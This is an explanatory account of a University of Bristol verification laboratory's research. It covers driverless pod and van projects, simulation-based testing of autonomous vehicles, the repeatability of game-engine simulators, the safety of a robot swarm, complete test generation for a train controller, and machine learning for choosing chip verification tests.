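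CAPRI was a project on pods, small driverless vehicles for short journeys around places such as airports, hospitals and shopping centres. It had 20 partners, led by the engineering company AECOM, and more than £4.2 million of public funding. The partners planned four trials, starting on private land at Filton Airfield near Bristol and ending on roads around the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London.

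The lab's task was to help create a "Digital MOT", named after the regular roadworthiness test for British cars. According to the University of Bristol's *CAPRI (Connected & Autonomous POD on-Road Implementation)*, researchers at Warwick would contribute knowledge of how accidents happen, and the testers needed a method for turning that knowledge into tests that would run in a reasonable time. In September 2019 the pods carried members of the public around the Olympic Park. Visitors booked rides through an app, with help from staff at the stops, according to UWE Bristol's *Academics play role in public trial of driverless pods*.

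Charge Automotive, later renamed Arrival, led ROBOPILOT, a project on electric delivery vans. T&VS was a partner in both ROBOPILOT and CAPRI. A funders' panel considered the ROBOPILOT proposal in February 2017, possibly before the lab existed. Innovate UK's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles 2 Stream 1 CRD Competition Results* lists a proposed grant of £220,161 for the University of Bristol, about 3% of the total. The partners aimed to drive a ten-mile route on public roads in all weathers. A van later completed typical depot tasks with no one inside, but New Atlas' *Arrival's delivery van demos its autonomous chops at a UK parcel depot* reports that tests of the system on British public roads had not yet begun.

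The lab also worked with Thales on vehicle security. A master's student with little experience in the field showed that a few lines of code could stop a modern car's braking system from working properly.

### Pedestrians with a testing goal

Trials on the road can't show that a vehicle handles rare events safely, because they would take too long. Suppose the true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, testers need a clean record long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

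*n* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive that far. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) cites this estimate as a reason to make rare events more common in simulation.

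Their method gives simulated pedestrians the goal of creating a useful test. Like the human-robot tests at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, it uses belief-desire-intention agents, but here the agents watch the car during the test and choose when to act.

The team tried the method on one assertion, that the car must avoid a pedestrian whenever it can. At 20 miles per hour the car needs 12 metres to stop. A test reveals little if the pedestrian steps out closer than that, because even a perfect car would hit them, or much farther ahead, because avoiding them is easy. The team therefore counted a test as effective only if a pedestrian entered the car's path between 12 and 21 metres ahead. The car covers those nine metres in one second.

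The world was a straight road 99 metres long with a pavement on each side, split into squares of 1.5 metres. Between one and 20 pedestrians started at random places on the pavements, and the team compared four ways of controlling them:

- **Random:** at each step, the pedestrian stands still or moves in any direction.
- **Constrained random:** the pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses at a random moment.
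- **Proximity:** the pedestrian walks along the pavement and crosses when the car comes within 15 squares.
- **Election:** the pedestrians within that range choose the one nearest the car, and only that one crosses.

Each behaviour had 1,000 runs, and all four used the same starting positions. These are the results with three pedestrians. The third column can be calculated from the second.

| Behaviour | Effective tests | Runs per 100 effective tests | Processor time for the agents | Lines of code |
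|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | about 234 | 0.09 s | 23 |
| Constrained random | 56.0% | about 179 | 0.08 s | 82 |
| Proximity | 85.5% | about 117 | 0.37 s | 86 |
| Election | 71.7% | about 139 | 0.49 s | 235 |

Chance and colleagues conclude that directed agents generate twice as many effective tests as random ones. That holds when the proximity rule is compared with purely random movement. Compared with constrained random generation, a fairer baseline because it is closer to what chip engineers do, the rule generates about 50% more. That is still a large gain for four extra lines of code. The advantage shrinks as pedestrians are added, and with well over ten, at least one is usually in the right place even when they all move randomly.

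The more elaborate election rule was slightly better with a single pedestrian and clearly worse with more. It allows only one attempt per test, whereas the proximity rule lets several people cross. The team preferred election for realism, because a crowd doesn't normally step into the road together. Their numerical measure of natural behaviour can't show which rule is more realistic, because it mainly penalises time spent in the road and the paper reports its results inconsistently. With three pedestrians, election is far ahead in the table but behind proximity in the text.

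Directed agents needed four to five times as much processor time as random ones, but they reached an effective test in fewer simulated steps, about 6.8 for proximity agents against 9.1 for random ones. In a detailed simulator, where each step takes a lot of computation, that saving could easily outweigh the extra processor time the agents need.

The car in this experiment never braked or steered. The team measured how well the pedestrian agents set up a test and did not record whether the car passed. Because the car moved at a constant speed, an engineer could have calculated in advance when a pedestrian should step out. Agents should be most useful against a car that slows, swerves or hesitates, which the experiment did not include. Chance and colleagues planned to add more assertions and road layouts. They also wanted to use coverage results to change the agents' goals, an idea they took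 from Eder's 2006 chip study with Flach and Hsueh.

### Whether a simulator repeats itself

Simulation-based testing is much less useful if identical runs give different results. An engineer can't trace a fault that disappears on the second run, and an assertion about collisions means little if the same test sometimes ends in a collision and sometimes in a near miss. This is a serious problem for testing driverless cars because many of their simulators run on game engines, whose makers care more about speed than repeatability.

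Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, looked for the causes of non-determinism in game engines and measured its effect. When several processor cores share the work, the order of the calculations can change from run to run, which can change the rounding error. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Rounding alone, which people often blame, does not make runs differ, because a computer that repeats the same sum in the same order makes the same error. Some engines also vary the time step of their physics calculations to keep up with the display.

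The team used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They fixed the time step at 0.05 seconds and gave cars and pedestrians set routes around a T-junction. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times and recorded every position ten times a second. They then calculated how much the position of each car or pedestrian varied across the runs at each moment, measured as a standard deviation, and reported the largest value for any car or pedestrian at any moment.

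They set a tolerance of one centimetre, because a metre would be too coarse to separate a collision from a near miss and a very small tolerance would flag harmless noise. Other programs kept the machine up to 95% busy to imitate a heavy workload.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Up to 75% load, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
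| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | practically zero | practically zero |

Both scenarios in which a car hit something exceeded the tolerance at every load, while the two without a collision exceeded it only above 75% load. In the worst case, a second, uninvolved car began to stray about five seconds after the collision, so one collision can make the results unreliable for everything else on the road.

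The obvious technical fixes did little. In earlier tests, Unreal's settings for greater determinism made no significant difference. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under heavy load but did not remove it. Restricting the simulator to one processor core gave a 2% improvement.

Chance and colleagues therefore advise engineers to stop a test at the first collision and keep the load at or below 75%. Stopping early loses little when the assertion is that the car must not hit anyone, because the collision has already decided the result, but it prevents engineers from studying what happens next, such as a pile-up. The load limit restricts how many simulations a team can run at once on one machine.

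With both rules in place, every scenario met the tolerance, one of them by only 0.02 centimetres. But the measure can still miss rare, large deviations. In a preliminary trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were out by more than ten centimetres. The team reported the largest deviation instead of an average so that such cases would not be hidden. However, the figure they reported is a standard deviation across runs, which is itself a kind of average. If three runs in 1,000 stray by ten centimetres and the rest agree, the standard deviation is about 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance.

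The 75% limit applies to one computer and one version of the software, so the team proposed a procedure for finding the limits of any other set-up. Engineers choose scenarios and a tolerance, fix the simulator's time step and random seeds, and vary the load and other outside conditions one at a time. They then increase the number of repeats until they are confident that the largest deviation stays within the tolerance, and look for the conditions that make it exceed the tolerance.

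A simulator can also be repeatable without being realistic. The one that dropped BERT2's object too often would have been just as wrong if it had dropped the object on the same runs each time.

The cars in the CARLA study followed fixed routes, with no driving software making decisions. Chance and colleagues warn that such software, especially if it uses machine learning, can add its own variation and needs separate checks. Agents that react to the car could amplify small differences. A pedestrian who crosses when the car is 15 squares away might set off on one run and wait on the next because of a difference of a few millimetres.

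## Adaptive robots, swarms and new work on chips, 2020 to 2026

Engineers in the laboratory's first vehicle projects tested pods and vans against rules they had set beforehand. In November 2020 Eder joined a project on machines that change how they work after they leave the factory. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, funded it with £3 million over three and a half years. Shane Windsor, an aerospace engineer at Bristol, led the project and Eder was one of six investigators, so it was not the laboratory's own. According to the University of Bristol's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots*, the team was one of six in a national programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. It studied functionality, meaning what a system does, in three technologies that adapt in different ways: swarms of robots, soft robots with flexible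 parts, and drones.

### When a fixed specification does not fit

Verification checks a system against a specification. Windsor explained that a conventional system leaves the factory with a fixed specification and standards to meet, so everyone knows what it will do. If a drone learns a new way to land, the tests it passed earlier may be of little use in judging the new landing. A strict specification would forbid useful adaptation, while a very loose one would make passing the tests almost meaningless.

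The programme's researchers discussed this at a workshop in September 2021. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) set out ten open research challenges that came from it. On adaptive systems, they point out that aviation standards assume engineers will finish the requirements, design, building and testing before the aircraft flies. None of the standards they list covers drones that use machine learning to fly in uncertain conditions. They call for certification that continues while the system is in use.

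Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, similarly recommend monitoring adaptive systems as they run to make sure they stay trustworthy. Someone still has to decide what to monitor and what should happen when a check fails. For example, a delivery robot can stop and wait for help, but a drone in mid-air needs a different response.

A specification for driving is hard to write even when the machine does not adapt. Under Britain's Highway Code, the rule after overtaking is to move back to the left "as soon as you can" without cutting in. A learner picks up the meaning from an instructor, but a program needs a minimum gap and a time limit, and both depend on speed and traffic. Under the Code, drivers should also not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. To check this, engineers have to assume how the other driver will behave,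 and any safety claim based on that assumption fails if the driver does something else.

Rules can also conflict with the purpose of the journey. In a market square where people wander across the road, the car is safest waiting until the way is clear, but that could take all day. Creeping forward gets it through at some added risk. The specification has to define how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can't decide that alone, so Abeywickrama and colleagues want psychologists, lawyers, regulators and the public involved.

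They also warn that people leave out assumptions that seem obvious. In one example, engineers specify that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall and ask a program to construct a controller that meets this requirement. The program reports that no such controller exists, because nothing in the specification stops the walls from moving into the robot.

### A robot swarm in a cloakroom

Swarms are also difficult to assure because engineers program individual robots, but the behaviour that matters emerges as the robots interact with one another and their surroundings. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a process for assuring the safety of this behaviour, with requirements for the swarm as a whole. The team included a sociologist and a medical ethicist as well as engineers and computer scientists.

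Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, then tested some of those requirements on a swarm that runs a public cloakroom. Five round robots, each 25 centimetres across, wandered at random around a room 3.7 metres square. They looked for three carriers, the platforms that hold people's belongings, and took them to a strip along one wall. The study concentrated on two safety requirements:

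- **Fire exit:** no robot may enter a red zone in front of the exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it.
- **Standing still:** fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary for over ten seconds outside the delivery area. In a swarm of five, that means none.

Eder and others had compared proof, simulation and experiment for the BERT2 handover, and the team extended that approach. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator with perfect object detection, and ten in a detailed one that modelled friction and collisions and ran the same code as the real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They averaged the results, sorted the probabilities into five levels and used them to build models for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the BERT2 study. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots and tracked them with overhead cameras.

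Every method showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. In the model built from the simple simulation, PRISM found a robot in the red zone after about 11 seconds. The table gives the average time per 200-second trial for the detailed simulation and the real robots.

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
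| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement between PRISM and the simulations adds little confidence, because the PRISM models were built from the simulation data and could hardly reveal a danger that the simulations had missed. In the BERT2 study, the team first built the formal model separately, so a disagreement could expose a mistake. The real robots provided more independent evidence. They spent longer in the zones than the simulated robots on all three measures, so an engineer who relied on the simulator would have underestimated the hazard. The size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only five real trials and positions were missing for 10 to 21% of the recording time.

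The failure itself is unsurprising. The robots had no means of recognising the fire exit, since the tape on the floor was only for the observers. The red zone covers about 11.5% of the room. If five robots were scattered evenly at random, the chance of finding at least one of them there would be

1 − (1 − 0.115)⁵ ≈ 46%

That is about 91 seconds in every 200, more than either result in the table. Explaining the violations doesn't require any complicated interaction between robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it, then repeating the whole procedure.

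The models were more useful for showing how the robots spent their time. In the simple simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding collisions than searching, picking up or delivering, which could leave them dodging one another indefinitely. The team planned to add random time limits to prevent this. The team did not test the rule about standing still on the real robots. The robots' program also stayed the same throughout, so the study dealt with emergent behaviour but not with machines that learn new behaviour in use.

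### Complete tests for the parts that stay fixed

Testing can give a much stronger guarantee for the parts of an autonomous vehicle that don't adapt. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes how to generate a "complete" set of tests for a software module. Every correct program passes all the tests in such a set, and every faulty program fails at least one.

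Their example is the controller of a driverless freight train. It reads the train's position and speed, the distance it has permission to travel and a signal for obstacles, then tells the engine to accelerate, coast or brake. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into classes that the controller should treat alike. The train has 28. One is "the power is off", whatever the other inputs are.
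2. Reduce the controller's model to a finite state machine, a diagram of states and the transitions between them. This one has six states.
3. Apply a standard algorithm that generates enough input sequences to reach every state, try every class of input there and check which state follows. It produced about 600 tests, none longer than four steps.
4. Replace each class with actual numbers, such as a speed of 0.01 metres per second.

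The guarantee holds if the program has no more internal states than the model and branches on the same conditions. If a programmer had added a hidden counter that disables the brakes at the tenth stop, for example, no four-step test would reach the fault. Engineers can check both assumptions by analysing the source code, which developers of safety-critical software have to make available anyway. If they could not rule out extra states, the number of tests needed would grow exponentially with the number of possible extra states.

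The proof also applies only to the module. It takes the obstacle signal as given, so a train whose sensor misses a fallen tree could pass every test and still crash. Many of the 600 tests also make no sense as journeys. In one, the train seems to arrive near its destination without having approached it. For the whole train, Eder and colleagues propose running realistic scenarios in parallel in cloud simulators and on real equipment. Software agents would choose the next step of each test as it runs, to raise coverage. Experts would still have to decide which scenarios are realistic.

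### Choosing which random tests to simulate

The laboratory had meanwhile continued its work on chips. Two doctoral students, Nyasha Masamba and Xuan Zheng, worked with the chip maker Infineon to speed up coverage closure. The University of Bristol's *Towards machine learning techniques for coverage-directed test generation* describes Masamba's project as a way to apply the reinforcement learning from the BERT2 tests to chips. The studies that followed took a simpler approach, leaving the random generator unchanged and using machine learning to choose which of its tests to simulate.

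This makes sense when a test takes much longer to run than to generate. The unit studied processes radar signals for driver assistance in Infineon's AURIX chips. Verifying it had taken nearly 2 million random tests of about two hours each, which occupied around 1,000 machines for six months. Engineers also spent several months writing constraints by hand to reach the remaining goals.

In *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification*, Masamba, Eder and Blackmore (2022) trained programs on tests with known results. As in Eder's 2006 study, they learned about goals that no test had hit by using tests that had hit similar goals. The verification engineers had already sorted related goals into nearly 200 groups.

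For each group of goals with gaps, they collected the tests that had hit at least one goal in the group and an equal number that had hit none. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets using the tests' 300 or so settings. The classifier then picked the most promising unsimulated test for that group. In a toy example, the tests that hit a group mostly take their input from the radar receiver, so the classifier would skip a new test that reads from memory.

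Selection by novelty needs no coverage results. It picks tests unlike the earlier ones, on the assumption that they will probably make the chip do something new. Zheng, Eder and Blackmore tried several versions in *Using Neural Networks for Novelty-based Test Selection to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure* (2022). In one, a neural network learns to compress each simulated test into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds familiar tests well, so a large error marks a test as novel.

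Another version does use coverage, but only to measure how rare a test's results are. Each goal that a test hits adds 1/(*h*√*h*) to its score, where *h* is the number of simulated tests that have hit that goal. A goal hit by four tests adds 1/8, and one hit by 100 adds 1/1,000. A network learns to predict this score for tests nobody has run yet.

*Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) compared and combined the two approaches. The table shows how many fewer tests than random selection each method needed to reach 99% coverage of the radar unit.

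| Study | Method | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Masamba and colleagues | Supervised, decision tree | 6.2% |
| Masamba and colleagues | Supervised, naive Bayes (a simple probability-based classifier) | 18.6% |
| Masamba and colleagues | Novelty | 15.8% |
| Masamba and colleagues | Decision tree, then novelty | 18.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Novelty, rebuilding error | 44.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Predicted rarity of coverage | 47.6% |

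Masamba and colleagues conclude from the hybrid study that looking for varied, or novel, tests speeds up coverage more than targeting gaps in coverage. Their naive Bayes result weakens that conclusion, because naive Bayes beat novelty at 99% coverage. The decision tree's advantage is that engineers can read its rules.

The larger savings that Zheng and colleagues report are not directly comparable, because they used a different set of goals, 8,409 instead of about 6,000. Their baseline was strict, though, since they compared their methods with the 50th-best of 5,000 runs of random selection. The networks took 19 to 33 hours of computing in total, which is little given that a single test takes two hours.

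Real projects may save less. To avoid months of simulation, both students used stored results for about 86,000 tests. About 3,000 of these came from the finished project and together reached every goal, so the selector was choosing from a set that was certain to contain useful tests. Engineers on a new chip cannot be sure of that. Masamba and colleagues nevertheless apply their 18% saving to the full project and estimate that it would save 360,000 tests, or 1.5 months. At two hours per test on 1,000 machines, that many tests would take only one month.

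Beyond 99% coverage, supervised selection was also not significantly better than random selection, and the researchers expected engineers to deal by hand with the 60 or so hardest goals that remained. The studies measured coverage, not the number of bugs found.

The radar tests differed only in their settings, but in many designs the order of the inputs matters too. In *Detecting Stimuli with Novel Temporal Patterns to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure* (2024), Zheng, Blackmore and Buckingham looked for unusual sequences in tests of a commercial bus bridge, which passes data between different parts of a system. Their best method reached 98.5% coverage with 26.9% fewer tests than random selection, while two earlier novelty methods saved only about 2% and 10%. Zheng received a doctorate for this research in February 2025. Zheng's *Intelligent Stimulus Selection to Accelerate Coverage Closure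 of Simulation-Based Verification* reports savings of 47% at 99.5% coverage for the radar unit and 26% at 98.5% for the bus bridge.

### Why the methods have not reached industry

Earlier research had produced similar results. Bennett and Eder (2025), in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, traced the idea back to 1997 and found that two decades of research had not carried over into industrial practice. Chip companies still relied mainly on random tests that experts steered by hand.

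One reason is that engineers can't easily tell which method would suit their chip. Researchers have tried their methods on everything from simple arithmetic units to whole processors, and success on one design is weak evidence that a method will work on another. About three quarters of the designs were neither public nor described well enough to reproduce easily, often because companies wanted to protect them. Researchers didn't state the size of about a third of the coverage models, and they tended to report a method's benefits without the resources needed to run it.

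Many studies also treat learning as a one-time step on a finished design. In a real project the design changes every week or so, and a model trained on last month's version may be inaccurate for the current one. Setting up the learning takes expertise that verification teams may not have. The Infineon studies share some of these weaknesses, since they used a private design and stored results from a completed project. But Bennett and Eder consider test selection easier than most methods to add to an existing testbench. They recommend open designs, shared data and common benchmarks, so that companies can compare methods and show researchers which problems matter.

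Research has continued since the review. *NOVA* (2025) combines test selection with automatic tuning of the random generator, and *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure* (2026) uses formal verification to help reach the last coverage goals. Both cite the Bristol work. They are evidence of interest among researchers, but it is unclear whether chip companies now use such methods routinely.

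### People, seminars and new funding

Chris Bennett worked at Jaguar Land Rover and on the adaptive-systems project before turning to machine learning for chip tests. He presented the findings of the review, *A Survey of Research on Machine Learning for Test-Based Verification*, to chip engineers in Bristol. This work is part of a British consortium's effort to develop microprocessors for aerospace and other harsh environments.

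Junaid Bocus and Senhui Qiu continued Eder's older interest in energy. The University of Bristol's *TSL Seminar Series Archive, 2024-2025 Academic Year* describes their research for SUPERIOT, an EU project on small connected devices that communicate by light or radio and harvest their own power. Akinobu Goto, an engineer at Nissan, joined the laboratory in February 2022 for a two-year visit to study how driverless cars can earn the trust of other road users on busy streets. Goto had developed a way to plan a car's path in real time.

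The laboratory also holds public seminars, usually at midday on Wednesdays. According to the University of Bristol, each consists of a 20 to 30 minute talk and 30 minutes of discussion. The series was meant to be weekly, but *TSL Seminar Series, 2025-2026 Academic Year* lists only six talks, from October 2025 to 25 March 2026. In October, Bennett and Anas Shrinah, an honorary member of the laboratory who teaches in Amman, presented a drone-testing tool. Shrinah had led the development of the tool, which was the overall winner of an international competition in 2025. Their extended version uses a simplified flight simulator to produce training data about ten times faster than the detailed one. In the March talk, Rajarshi Roy of the University of Liverpool explained how programs can learn formal specifications from examples of a system's behaviour.

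The University of Bristol's research portal lists Eder as principal investigator on two grants, AI for Productive Research and Innovation in Electronics (February 2024 to January 2029) and Co-AIMS, a hub on AI for sustainable manufacturing (October 2025 to October 2032). Universities often use that title for the person in charge of their own share of a joint grant, so the entries do not show that she leads either hub as a whole.
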